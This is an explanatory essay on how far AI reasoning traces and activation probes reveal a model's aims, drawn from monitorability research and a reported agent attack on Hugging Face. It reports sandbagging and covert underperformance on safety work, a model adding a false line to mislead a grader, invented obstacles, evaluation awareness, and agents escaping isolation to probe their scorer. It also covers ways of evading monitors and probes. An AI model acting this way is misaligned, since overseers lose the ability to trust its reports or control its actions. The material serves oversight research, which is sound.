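Traces are worth protecting only while they reveal something, and in July 2025 about forty researchers warned that they might stop doing so. Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni led the group, whose members worked at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, universities, nonprofits and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI). Their position paper, *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, gave two reasons to expect misbehaviour to show up in a trace. Models have to write out their reasoning on hard tasks, and they tend to do so on easy ones even when they don't need to.

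A model could lose the habit of thinking out loud, for instance because it learned that somebody was reading. The need to write is more likely to last, because a network can compute only so much in one pass and has to put longer reasoning into text, but a different design could reduce that need. Korbak's group also accepted that even on a hard task, a model might write out only the innocent-looking part of its reasoning. They urged developers to measure monitorability, publish the results with each model, and consider going back to an earlier snapshot if training had made the model harder to monitor. Monitorability is how well a monitor can tell from the available evidence whether a system is misbehaving.

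### What OpenAI's score measures

OpenAI researchers published a set of such tests in December 2025. Guan, Wang and colleagues, in *Monitoring Monitorability*, describe three kinds:

- Intervention tests change something in the prompt and ask the monitor whether the change influenced the model. In one, the prompt warns that nobody will deploy the model if it shows advanced knowledge of cybersecurity. A model given this warning reasoned, "So choose C to be wrong. Do it."
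- Process tests use problems with very few routes to a solution, such as a maths problem that requires a particular theorem. The monitor has to find that route in the trace.
- Outcome-property tests use tasks where the result gives the model away. If a coding task is impossible and the code passes its tests anyway, the model must have tampered with something.

The intervention tests resemble the hint experiments, with an added safeguard. The researchers tell the monitor that the model saw the warning even in runs where it didn't, so a monitor that always reports influence will wrongly flag those runs and score lower.

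They score each combination of model and monitor with one number:

score = true positive rate × true negative rate

The true positive rate is the share of runs with the behaviour that the monitor flags, and the true negative rate is the share of runs without it that the monitor passes. A monitor that flags every run scores 1 × 0 = 0, and one that flags runs at random half the time scores 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25.

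Guan and colleagues chose this score because more familiar measures depend on how often a model misbehaves. If both rates are 0.99, 99% of the monitor's flags are correct when half of all runs involve cheating, but only about 9% are correct when one run in 1,000 does. The score is 0.98 in both cases, so researchers can use it to compare a model that cheats often with one that rarely does.

An adjudicator has a different problem, because the case before them usually turns on a single flag or a single clean trace. These two invented monitors have the same score:

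| | Monitor A | Monitor B |
|---|---|---|
| True positive rate | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| True negative rate | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| Score | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Likelihood ratio of a flag | 0.8 / 0.1 = 8 | 0.9 / 0.2 = 4.5 |
| Likelihood ratio of no flag | 0.2 / 0.9 = 0.22 | 0.1 / 0.8 = 0.125 |
| Probability after a flag, from odds of 1 to 10 | 44% | 31% |
| Probability after no flag, from the same odds | 2.2% | 1.2% |

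An accuser would prefer a flag from Monitor A, while a defendant would prefer a pass from Monitor B. With a score of 0.72, the likelihood ratio for a flag could be anything from about 3.6 upwards.

The problem is worst for good monitors. Guan and colleagues note that their true negative rates are often close to 1, so the score mostly tracks the true positive rate. But if the true positive rate is 0.7, raising the true negative rate from 0.99 to 0.999 increases the score only from 0.693 to 0.699, while the likelihood ratio rises from 70 to 700, a tenfold increase in evidential weight. An adjudicator should ask for both rates and for the number of innocent runs used to estimate the true negative rate.

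Both rates also depend on the particular model and monitor. Guan and colleagues give the example of a model that reasons candidly in French but whose monitor can't read French.

Guan and colleagues found at the end of 2025 that most leading models were monitorable, though not perfectly. Monitors did better with longer traces, and a monitor given only the trace did much better than one given only the actions. Reinforcement learning had not materially reduced monitorability. A developer could also make reasoning easier to monitor by replacing a large model that reasons briefly with a smaller one that reasons for longer, though this takes some extra computation. Guan and colleagues released most of the test data and the scoring code in April 2026, so outside laboratories can now run many of these tests.

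### What changed during 2026

In March, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* reported that frontier models still had little control over what their traces contained. It tested CoT controllability, which is how often a model can follow instructions about what its trace may contain, on more than 13,000 tasks. Each task paired a benchmark problem with an instruction such as avoiding a keyword or writing only in lower case. Current frontier models complied in 0.1% to 15.4% of traces. If a model can't keep one word out of its trace on request, it probably can't keep a secret plan out either. According to The Decoder's *AI models can barely control their own reasoning*, GPT-5.2 was told to avoid the word "XOR" but used it, noticed the mistake, and then used it four more times.

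OpenAI called this reassuring, but said it did not understand why control was so low or whether it would stay low. Six months later it released GPT-6 Astra, with these results in OpenAI's system card:

| Test | GPT-5.5 Thinking | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controls traces of 750 to 1,250 tokens (OpenAI) | 1.7% | 16.1% | 60.9% |
| Controls its trace (AISI) | – | 48% | 93% |
| Maths it can do without writing (AISI) | – | 3.6 minutes | 30.9 minutes |

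The last row measures no-CoT capability, which is how difficult a task the model can do without writing any reasoning. AISI finds the difficulty at which the model solves half of the competition problems, and expresses it as the time a strong student would need. AISI cautions that some of the problems may have been in Astra's training data, which would inflate the figure.

The two controllability tests gave very different figures for Sol, so their percentages aren't interchangeable. But both tests show that Astra has far more control than its predecessor.

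AISI's *Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, May 2026) drew on 25 expert interviews to set out how the means of overseeing AI were likely to erode. In AISI's follow-up, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2 December 2026), Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues report that many of the properties that make models monitorable are weakening, some faster than they had anticipated. 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026) gives the report's figure for Astra's capability without chain of thought as about 40 minutes, compared with at most about 6 for the models AISI had tested earlier. Recent models are also better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning, although they struggle to keep this up when a trace runs to tens of thousands of words. AISI measured this only when it explicitly told models to leave the content out, and gives no figure for how often they do so in ordinary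 use.

These results weaken the defence's argument that a complicated plan would have left notes in the trace. The more a model can do without writing, the fewer plans that argument covers. (Minutes of competition maths don't convert into minutes of planning an escape, so somebody would still have to test the particular task.)

### What Astra leaves out

OpenAI also ran its monitorability suite on Astra without asking the model to hide anything. A monitor that read only the trace did worse than it had with Sol at most trace lengths, mainly because Astra wrote less and more often wrote nothing or almost nothing. When OpenAI compared longer traces of equal length, the difference was much smaller.

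Some of it remained. In one set of health questions, adding a patient's opinion to the prompt shifted Astra's answers, but its traces gave reasons that looked independent of the opinion. On impossible coding tasks, Astra often described its workaround as ordinary modularisation, while Sol wrote more openly that it was getting round the constraint. OpenAI doesn't regard this as necessarily deliberate. Still, an adjudicator who read both models' traces for the same kind of cheating would find something close to a confession in Sol's and what looked like routine engineering in Astra's.

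Telling Astra to make itself easier to monitor had no visible benefit. Astra's actions, on the other hand, were easier to interpret than Sol's.

OpenAI found no evidence that Astra can hide necessary reasoning inside text about something else. It infers that the risk of a model evading its monitors may be largely limited to misconduct that requires no written reasoning. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Astra is hard to monitor*, objects that the writing a task requires need not be incriminating. In his example, someone plotting a revolution can usefully keep a notebook that the secret police will read, as long as it contains only train times and the price of eggs.

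Mowshowitz seems right about this, and it matters a great deal for the hypothetical dispute. An agent planning to move its weights out would need notes on file sizes, network speeds and backup schedules, but so would an agent making an honest backup. Only the purpose differs, and the agent wouldn't need to write that down because it takes no working out. By contrast, METR's monitor did so well partly because an honest solver had no reason to count the characters in a line of Latin.

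A later case of this kind involved Astra, which had not been instructed to misbehave. *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks* quotes OpenAI as reporting in November that the model had been doing poor work on safety research. OpenAI's researchers noticed Astra adding unnecessary prerequisites, abandoning solutions that worked, and reporting obstacles that didn't exist or that it had caused itself. They then gave it matched coding tasks. Astra met about 10% of the hidden marking criteria when they presented a task as safety research, and about 16% when they presented it as capabilities work.

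In most of the original sessions, the trace contained no obvious decision to underperform, and OpenAI's monitors didn't flag the behaviour as misalignment. The traces did contain some warning signs, but usually nothing stronger than a brief ethical doubt. Marcus Williams of OpenAI says there is no evidence of a strategy, and thinks the model may have found the tasks dubious without wanting to refuse them. He may well be right, but a red line based on purpose would require someone to establish whether the behaviour was reluctance or sabotage, and these traces mostly don't show which it was.

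More deliberate tests support the same conclusion. When OpenAI and AISI instruct models to get past a monitor, the newest ones succeed more often than earlier ones did. In OpenAI's sabotage tests, its most sensitive monitors still caught nearly every attempt when given the actions as well as the trace, but OpenAI doubts it could reliably catch a model that was secretly underperforming on purpose.

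### Tests that the model recognises

All these measurements come from tests, and current models' reasoning increasingly mentions that they may be in one. Apollo Research found that Astra's reasoning mentioned being evaluated in 41.1% of samples, compared with 27.7% for GPT-5.5 at the same effort setting. The figure was 50.6% at Astra's highest setting. Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour it saw were not substantial evidence about Astra's alignment either way.

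OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, showed more signs of evaluation awareness than GPT-6 Astra and was better at evading trace monitoring in some tests, according to the system card passages in Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that in 96% of cases, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation.

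The two rates in a likelihood ratio come from test runs, so they won't apply to the incident if the agent behaves or writes differently when it suspects a test. The bias could go in either direction. A model might write less about a forbidden aim in a test because it expected a reader, or more because it thought the test was only an exercise.

### The dispute over causes

OpenAI initially attributed the drop to Astra being more intelligent. Korbak, who had joined the company by then, gave this explanation publicly and ruled out both direct training pressure on traces and changes to the architecture. In *Astra appears to think without showing its work*, Constantin (2026) points out that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had co-written the 2025 paper that asked developers to report this kind of change.

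Mowshowitz accepts that capability explains much of the drop, but he doesn't think it explains all of it. Earlier models led him to expect that Astra could solve 5-to-9-minute problems without writing out its reasoning, not 30-minute ones. He also thinks the decline is concentrated in tests where a model might have something to lose if its reasoning were read, such as those involving destructive actions. If Astra had already seen the maths problems, only the first argument would be much weaker.

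Another possible cause is recurrent depth. An ordinary network sends each token through its stack of layers once. A network with recurrent depth repeats some of the layers, which Understanding AI's *OpenAI's ironic credibility problem* describes as letting a model think for longer before each token of its trace. This weakens the 2025 argument that long reasoning must pass through text. According to Mowshowitz, Astra uses only a little recurrent depth, and OpenAI believes the damage so far is minimal.

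In November, Pachocki and other OpenAI researchers returned to the question in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026). They studied no-CoT capability and controllability as two rough indicators of how hard a model will be to monitor. They found that no-CoT capability improves as the base model gets better at predicting text, and with some changes to the architecture. Reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models can increase controllability. They expect traces to become harder to monitor as models become more intelligent.

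This gives architecture a larger role than Korbak's statement did, though the study still treats capability as a major cause. According to the Russian business magazine Инк, the researchers also stress that the ability to control a trace doesn't prove an intention to deceive, and in some tests the models with more control were no better at evading monitors.

The findings on reinforcement learning have changed direction within a year. In December 2025, reinforcement learning appeared to do no material harm to monitorability. In March 2026, OpenAI found that it reduced controllability, by more than a factor of ten in one small open-weight model. Astra's controllability then rose during reinforcement learning. OpenAI could not immediately explain why, though it was fairly confident that it had not put significant direct grading pressure on the traces. An expert witness who relied on the March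 result in September would have wrongly concluded that reinforcement learning had reduced Astra's controllability.

The last possible cause is training data about monitoring. The internet now has a lot of discussion about how AI companies read their models' reasoning, and a model trained on it may learn to write as though someone is always reading. This is plausible but still a guess, and Mowshowitz complains that OpenAI's explanation ignored the possibility.

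OpenAI dismissed Korbak, Balesni and a third safety researcher around the start of October. Understanding AI reports that the three had been raising concerns about keeping models' reasoning legible. OpenAI says that they mishandled sensitive information and that the dismissals had nothing to do with raising safety concerns. Whichever account is right, the company that built Astra holds most of the evidence about why the model changed.

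Which cause mattered most affects how well a test result from one model applies to others, although an adjudicator doesn't have to settle the question. If the cause is general capability, other developers' models should become harder to read at about the same level of ability. If it is recurrent depth, the problem is confined to networks that use it, and an inspector would need to know the architecture. If it is reinforcement learning or training data, two models of the same size and design could differ sharply, and so could two snapshots from one training run. Until researchers know more, nobody can safely assume that one model's error rates apply to another.

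### Fixing the weight for one model on one date

A change of model can affect a case. Suppose testers find that an older model writes about a forbidden plan in 80% of the runs where it has one, and its successor does so in 30%. Suppose also that each model produces such text in 1% of the runs where it has no such plan.

| | Older model | Newer model |
|---|---|---|
| Likelihood ratio of a written plan | 80 | 30 |
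| Likelihood ratio of a clean trace | 0.20 | 0.71 |
| Probability of a plan after a clean trace, from even odds | 17% | 41% |

The loss mainly hurts the defence, because a trace from the newer model that shows no sign of intent is now almost no evidence that there was none. A written plan is still strong evidence of intent, so it would be a mistake to respond to Astra's results by giving less weight to all traces.

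Greater controllability could hurt the accuser too, if it helps users plant incriminating text. If innocent runs of the newer model contained such text 5% of the time, the likelihood ratio of a written plan would drop from 30 to 6.

The date matters because developers replace models quickly. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September and GPT-6.2 Astra in November. Error rates from summer tests on Sol would already have been out of date for an incident involving either model, even though a customer might have noticed only a new version number.

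Readability can also vary with reasoning effort and task length. At medium reasoning effort, Astra's traces were much shorter than Sol's, and its monitorability was lower on almost every test. AISI found that Astra's raw reasoning was generally understandable but compressed, with more phrases of unclear meaning than before. It also has preliminary evidence that the reasoning becomes less legible late in a long task. Testers should therefore match the effort setting and task length of the disputed run, and examine late passages separately if the disputed sentence comes from one.

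Adjudicators should also check what the reader received. During AISI's tests of Astra, up to 80% of the reasoning summaries were missing from long simulated hacking runs. Adjudicators should not count a missing summary in the defence's favour, because it doesn't show that the reasoning was innocent.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) states that the company evaluates monitorability during training and again before deployment, so some measurements from around the date of an alleged incident should exist, but they won't cover every accusation. To measure how often a model writes about copying its weights, testers need the exact snapshot that was running at the time. If the developer has deleted it, they can test only its predecessor or successor, and the change from Sol to Astra shows how far off those results could be.

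## What can a model's activations add or contradict?

If the developer has kept both the snapshot and the complete text of a run, investigators can recompute the activations and search them for the aim. In the hypothetical dispute, the defence already has one such reading, from a deception probe that raised no alarm during the backup. The value of that reading depends on what the probe detects and how often it misses.

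### How a probe works

At each token, every layer updates a list of thousands of numbers, called activations. To train a deception probe, researchers collect honest and deceptive responses, usually by instructing a model to tell the truth in some cases and lie in others. They record the activations at one layer and fit a weight to each, so that the weighted sum, or score, tends to be high for deception and low for honesty. If there were only two activations, with weights of 2 and −1, values of 3 and 1 would score 5, while values of 1 and 4 would score −2. The weights define a direction in the space of possible activations, and the score measures how far the activations lie along it.

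Researchers usually report a probe's AUROC, which is the chance that it scores a randomly chosen deceptive response higher than a randomly chosen honest one. The score a probe gives a response isn't itself a probability. A perfect probe has an AUROC of 1, a useless one has 0.5, and one below 0.5 tends to score honest responses higher than deceptive ones. To use a probe as an alarm, researchers must also choose a threshold, often the score that only 1% of ordinary answers exceed.

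A probe can rank responses well and still flag no lies. In *The Geometry of Lies*, Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues (2026) tested one on cases where Llama-3.3-70B denied knowing the answers to hazardous questions. It had an AUROC of 0.936 but flagged none of the 139 lies, because they all scored below the threshold. A probe built the same way at an earlier layer had an AUROC of 0.109. Even with thresholds set separately for each kind of lie, at a false-positive rate of 1%, the best of six detectors caught 47% of lies. A flag from that detector would multiply the odds of a lie by 47, but the absence of a flag would only multiply them by 0.54.

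Small mistakes in setting the threshold also matter. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026) re-examined a well-known probe that had reportedly caught 96% of lies at a 1% false-positive rate. The released code had set the threshold using scores for individual tokens instead of whole responses, and correcting this reduced the detection rate to 73.2%. If a response were equally likely to be a lie or not before testing, and the probe didn't flag it, the chance that it was a lie would be 21%, rather than the 4% implied by the original figure.

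### Changing the activations

A high probe score shows only that a pattern in the activations accompanies deception. To test whether the pattern affects behaviour, researchers can rerun the model while pushing its activations along the probe's direction, or while replacing their component along that direction with an average value. They also need to try random directions for comparison, because almost any disturbance will change some answers.

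Li and colleagues studied DeepSeek-14B's security reasoning on 200 code-analysis tasks. Their probes detected three reasoning steps with AUROCs of 0.84 to 0.98, though classifiers that used only the text did about as well. When they removed the activation direction associated with identifying a vulnerability, the model's verdict changed in 15 of 59 cases, compared with 5 to 11 for each of five random directions. The identification also disappeared from 13 of the 27 responses that had contained it. This is fairly weak evidence that the direction influenced the answers, because the p-values were 0.051 and 0.034 without correction for multiple tests, and only 36 of the 59 pairs of verdicts were clear enough to compare.

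A direction in a model's activations that helps detect deception may have little effect on behaviour. Al Zami's team gave Llama 27 role-play scenarios in which it had a reason to hide an unfavourable fact. When they pushed its activations along a direction derived from deceptive and honest characters, disclosure fell from 48% to 20%. Pushing along an ordinary deception probe's direction had no clear effect.

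Researchers can also start with a known influence and search for where it acts. Li and colleagues gave DeepSeek-14B multiple-choice questions with a note stating that a Stanford professor favoured a wrong option. On 48 questions, the model answered correctly without the note and chose the professor's option with it. The researchers copied activations from runs without the note into runs with it, and measured how much of the preference for the correct answer returned:

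restoration = (patched margin − hinted margin) / (clean margin − hinted margin)

Each margin measures how strongly the model prefers the correct option over the hinted one. In an invented example, the margin is 4 without the note, −2 with it and 1 after patching. Patching recovers 3 of the 6 points lost, so restoration is 0.5.

The researchers ran seven versions of this test. Only an exploratory scan found more restoration in the switched answers than in the controls, and that difference disappeared when they retested the most promising locations. The note very probably caused those switches, so failing to isolate an influence inside a network is poor evidence that it doesn't exist.

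### When the trace looks innocent

Activations could be most useful after training has removed signs of cheating from a model's reasoning trace. *When Monitors Fail, the Model Still Knows*, a 2026 paper from the machine learning conference ICML, reproduced in open models the obfuscated cheating that Baker's team had found at OpenAI. Its two environments were Mostly Basic Programming Problems, which could be solved honestly, and Largest Island, which rewarded only cheating. Probes on the activations during reasoning still detected a high proportion of the cheating after the monitor reading the traces had begun to miss it.

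This is the best reason to examine activations when a trace is clean. But recall measures only the share of cheating runs that a probe flags, and a probe that flagged every run would have perfect recall, so an adjudicator would also need its false-positive rate on honest runs. The training had rewarded the models for getting past a text monitor, not the probes, and Taufeeque's team has warned that models can learn to evade probes too. Cheating also made the activations during reasoning diverge from those during the answer, so a probe trained on one may not work on the other.

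Activations may also help when a model encodes its written reasoning. *Unsupervised decoding of encoded reasoning using language model interpretability* (2025) describes probes for specific concepts, such as the astronaut Sally Ride. Each probe's scores peaked where the encoded reasoning was about its concept, because the model's middle layers represented the encoded text much like ordinary language.

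### Lies unlike the training examples

Probes often fail on kinds of deception that they weren't trained on. In *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, Kumar (2026) trained probes on four sizes of Google's Gemma 3 using instructed lies, role-play, and answers that contradicted the model's own beliefs. Probes trained and tested on simple instructed lies had AUROCs of at least 0.998. When Kumar tested probes on a kind of deception they hadn't been trained on, the AUROCs ranged from 0.15 to 0.87.

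Kumar also found that the model had answered truthfully in 29% to 41% of the cases counted as instructed lies. The probes scored these cases as highly as the real lies, so they may have been detecting the instruction to deceive. A probe that detects the instruction could flag an honest agent whose prompt told it to lie, and miss an agent that deceived without being told to.

Some evidence suggests that detectors can generalize. Kumar restored AUROCs to about 0.98 on unfamiliar writing styles by adding varied styles to the training data. *Rift* (2026) reports that a detector built on a Qwen model also worked on two other model families, Phi-3 and SmolLM2, and that the signal carried over between languages. However, the lies in *Rift* also came from prompts.

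Cooney and colleagues tested lie-detection probes on 13 models they had trained to have hidden behaviours, such as deliberately doing badly at maths questions in English. The models discussed these behaviours in their reasoning traces but denied them when asked. One standard probe's balanced accuracy, the average of its true positive and true negative rates, fell from 0.85 on prompted lies to 0.52 on these models, barely better than chance. A new probe, which reads the activations as the model answers "did you lie?", fell from 0.81 to 0.65. A model that read the reasoning traces scored 0.82, partly because the researchers had selected models whose traces revealed their beliefs.

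Cooney and colleagues conclude that current detectors can't support confident claims about what a model believes. One example they give is the claim that there is less than a 5% chance that a model believes it has a goal of exfiltrating itself, which is almost exactly what the defence in the hypothetical dispute would like to claim.

One response is to build a separate probe for each type of deception. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) tried this for 16 types, but only half of the probes ranked among the best three for their own type. It is also unclear whether such probes work on agents that plan over many steps and use tools.

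### Turning activations into sentences

Newer methods produce text instead of a score. An activation oracle is a copy of a model, trained to answer questions about the original's activations. In *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026), researchers asked an oracle whether a model believed it was in evaluation or deployment. They asked with the two options in both orders, in case the oracle favoured the one it read last.

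An oracle in *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) was right 84% to 92.5% of the time on unfamiliar classification tasks where guessing would score 50%. Those tasks concerned properties such as a text's language, which is much easier to check than an aim. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (Torrielli and Schneider-Kamp, 2026) points out that oracles' answers come with no measure of confidence. Its best results came from listing the possible answers in advance and having the oracle score each one. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) warns that an oracle may also fail to report something that the activations contain.

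*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a method developed at Anthropic that doesn't need a question. It trains one model to describe activations in words and another to reconstruct the activations from the description. In one training run, Claude Mythos Preview used a macro despite instructions not to, then added a line to its script saying it hadn't. The descriptions of its activations presented that line as a way to mislead a grader, an aim that appeared nowhere in its written output.

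The researchers then tested causation in a simpler case. A user asked Claude Opus 4.6 for an odd number, but according to the system prompt, even numbers would earn a reward. The model nearly always gave an even number. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description of the model's activations, converted the edit into an activation direction, and added that direction at a single token. The model then gave odd numbers much more often than when they added a random direction. The description therefore probably captured something that influenced the choice.

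These descriptions also contain many invented details. In *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026) checked the versions Anthropic had released for four open models. Between 76% and 93% of the claims in the descriptions were unsupported or contradicted by the text the model had been reading. For one sentence about a singer's real name, the description gave three different false names. Even so, a separate model that read only the descriptions could classify the source texts correctly 79% to 86% of the time.

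The descriptions therefore often get the subject right and the details wrong. Lek and colleagues checked claims only against the source text, and we have no comparable way to check a claim about the model's aims. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues advise looking for themes that recur across many tokens. If a description named the server an agent planned to send its weights to, an investigator should treat the name as a lead to check in the logs.

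Sometimes the trace is more informative than the activation reader. In the blackmail test, suspicion of an evaluation appeared more often in Opus 4.6's traces than in the activation reader's descriptions, apparently because the researchers had sampled only 50 tokens from responses thousands of tokens long.

### What a silent probe means

A deception probe may detect nothing even when an agent has a forbidden aim, because the agent isn't hiding it. An agent that regarded escape as right, for example, might see nothing to conceal. *Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics* (2026) refers to this problem in its title. The defence will still argue that the probe detected nothing because the agent had no forbidden aim.

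The aim could also be present in a form that the probe can't detect. When Kumar restricted probes to a single dimension of the activations, their AUROCs were 0.61 to 0.80, but with five dimensions they exceeded 0.90 at all four model sizes. The relevant computation may be spread across still more dimensions, or occur at a layer or token that nobody examined.

Investigators can narrow down these explanations by giving the model the aim themselves. They could instruct the same snapshot to copy its weights to a simulated server, then count how often the probe flags runs in which the model tries. To use invented numbers, suppose the probe's false-positive rate is 1%. If it flags 90 of 100 such runs, the absence of a flag has a likelihood ratio of about 0.10, which helps the defence a lot. If it flags 5, the ratio is 0.96 and the absence of a flag is almost no evidence either way. However, the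 results of Cooney and colleagues suggest that a probe may do worse on an aim acquired in training than on one supplied in a prompt.

### Why the trace and the activations are not independent

A probe for escape plans might respond to the sentence "I'll copy my weights out" in an agent's chain of thought whether the agent meant it, was quoting somebody or was playing a part, because the sentence feeds into every later activation. In that case, the probe's result would not be independent of the chain of thought, and multiplying their likelihood ratios would count much of the same evidence twice.

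*Linear probes rely on textual evidence* reports that removing text that gave away the behaviour lowered probes' AUROCs by 8 to 38 points. For models that deliberately underperformed without writing about it, the AUROC was 0.51, compared with 0.89 when the probes could use textual clues. In a further sign that probes depend on text, Li and colleagues' probes had no greater advantage over text classifiers when DeepSeek-14B reread its own reasoning than when it read reasoning written by DeepSeek-70B.

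This dependence also affects how to interpret a conflict. If a probe for escape plans does not detect one even in a sentence that explicitly states it, investigators should first suspect a problem with the probe.

Examining activations at earlier tokens can partly separate the two sources, because activations at one token can't depend on later text. Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian, and descriptions of their activations mentioned Russian well before any appeared in the response. This finding led Anthropic's researchers to faulty training data. Signs of an escape plan in the activations before the agent had mentioned one would also add to the evidence, although a shutdown notice in the prompt might have introduced the idea without the agent adopting it.

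Al Zami and colleagues compared 78 lies with 112 honest answers in which Llama had written the same sentence, "I do not know the answer." The directions derived from deceptive characters were no better at separating them than the best random directions, which reached an AUROC of 0.733. A direction derived by contrasting questions the model could answer with questions nobody could answer reached 0.793. It also worked on Mistral and, narrowly, on Qwen, but not on Gemma, for which there were only 34 lies. Activations can therefore contain information that the words don't, though the lies and honest answers were answers to different questions, which could explain some of the difference.

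### What could defeat a stated aim?

Li and colleagues distinguish four properties that people tend to confuse in claims about reasoning traces. Their two case studies show that evidence for one property doesn't establish the others.

| Property | What it asks | Security study | Professor study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning visibility | Can an observer read the reasoning? | Yes | Yes |
| Mechanistic faithfulness | Does the trace reflect the computation behind the output? | Some causal evidence | Unresolved |
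| Mechanistic localisability | Can researchers isolate a compact cause? | Not established | Not found in seven tests |
| Behavioural monitorability | Can a particular monitor beat a simple baseline? | Not on exact labels | Yes, 22 of 22 cases |

A monitor can fail because it judges badly, even when the trace is faithful. In the security study, a jury of three OpenAI models received the code, the trace, the final answer and a reference answer, then labelled each analysis correct, partially correct or incorrect. The jury matched the human label for 42% of DeepSeek-14B's analyses, while always answering "correct" would have matched 53%. It recognised only 4 of the 34 incorrect analyses from the three models it judged. In one case it accepted a confident account of a memory error that could not happen as described.

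In the professor study, the monitor classified all 22 cases correctly, but so did a rule based only on the final answer, so the monitor's accuracy doesn't show whether the trace was faithful.

To prevent such confusion, Li and colleagues propose attaching a licensing statement to every claim about reasoning. The statement lists the property claimed, the evidence examined and its level of access, and each link in the chain from the model's computation to the monitor's verdict, marked as supported, unsupported or assumed. A conclusion is licensed if all the links it needs are supported, conditionally licensed if some are assumed and none is unsupported, and not licensed if any is unsupported.

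In the hypothetical dispute, the defence concludes that the agent had no plan to escape because a deception probe raised no alarm. This assumes that the probe would raise an alarm if the agent had such a plan. Nobody has tested that assumption, so the conclusion is at best conditionally licensed. If investigators planted an escape plan and the probe missed it, the conclusion would not be licensed at all.

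The defence would do better to find evidence in the activations of why the agent wrote the sentence. Suppose a probe indicates that the agent was treating the passage as fiction. To justify setting the stated aim aside, the defence should show that the probe can distinguish fictional plans from real ones in the same snapshot, even when the wording is identical. It should choose the layer and threshold before examining the disputed run, and show that the probe outperforms both random directions and a classifier given only the text. It should also show that removing the "fiction" direction changes whether the agent carries out such plans, and that the results of editing the trace's text support the same explanation.

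None of these studies includes such a test on a plan to escape. A deception probe that did not fire during an authorised backup falls far short of this standard, so it gives little reason to discount the sentence about copying weights.

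## What did traces show about motive in the Hugging Face attack?

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. This is the best-documented real attack by AI agents, but the researchers who investigated it had no activations to examine. OpenAI restricted access to the model behind most of the attack after the break-in. While OpenAI was still investigating, Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026) reported that people were asking, among other questions, "How did it rationalize its behavior?"

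OpenAI let three outsiders, Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, investigate the agents' motive. They spent six days at the company with about 1,300 raw transcripts, which contained the agents' reasoning as well as their actions. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), they concluded that the agents mainly wanted to learn how their test was scored, and that the agents knew the attack was out of scope.

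### A test that many agents couldn't pass

The test was ExploitGym, a set of exercises in which an agent must break into software through one specified flaw and retrieve a hidden string called a flag. Its creators estimate that 30% to 40% of the targets can't be broken into that way. OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents in parallel and meant to keep them isolated from each other. On 8 July, an agent with an impossible task found that it could leave messages for others in a shared software store. About 1,200 agents eventually used this message board to send more than 70,000 messages and files. Roughly 95% of the agents in the attack ran on an unreleased research model, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

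Within hours, the agents had worked out how to calculate the flag for any task and could have passed by submitting it. But they had read the paper describing ExploitGym and concluded that a scorer would read their transcripts and fail any agent that hadn't used the specified flaw. OpenAI had not set up such a check, but the agents spent days trying to fool it. On 10 July, one of them found working Hugging Face credentials on the internet. By the next afternoon, about 700 agents had joined an attack on Hugging Face's servers.

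### Answers or the scorer?

Hugging Face's investigators worked from about 17,600 recovered actions. According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*, they believed that the agent expected the platform to host benchmark solutions and was looking for them. This inference was reasonable because the only customer content the agents reached was five datasets that appeared to be linked to ExploitGym or to CyberGym, a similar benchmark, and someone stealing answers would look there.

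Someone trying to understand the scorer would also look in these datasets, because records of other agents' attempts might show how they had been scored. The choice of datasets is therefore strong evidence that the attack was about the benchmark, but it is about equally likely under either motive, so it barely helps to tell them apart.

The messages and traces help establish motive. The agents already had a way to calculate the flags, and one had confirmed on the message board that it worked. They also believed that a correct flag would not be enough, so the scorer's source code would have been much more useful to them than a stolen flag. A stolen worked solution would also have been more useful than a flag, since an agent could copy the method, but many agents were already confident that their own task had no solution. Much of this was on the message board, so an investigator could have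 learned it without reading any private reasoning.

Wijk and colleagues counted the motives by having AI analysts read the transcripts of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour and tag every reason each agent gave.

| Reason for joining the attack | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Task solutions, or records of other attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
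| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the software under attack | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

At least 86 of the 100 agents must have given both of the top two reasons, so these tags can't show which mattered more. The analysts also picked a primary motive for each agent, which was the scorer for about 60 and solutions or records of other attempts for about 30.

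Some agents had only a vague idea of what they were looking for. JAN183411, which got its own code running on Hugging Face's servers and then coordinated other attackers, hoped to find earlier agents' logs for its exact task. It reasoned, "Even if all failed, logs could have novel exploration". This goal is closer to finding a solution than to finding the scorer, so one of the most important attackers may not have shared the majority's motive.

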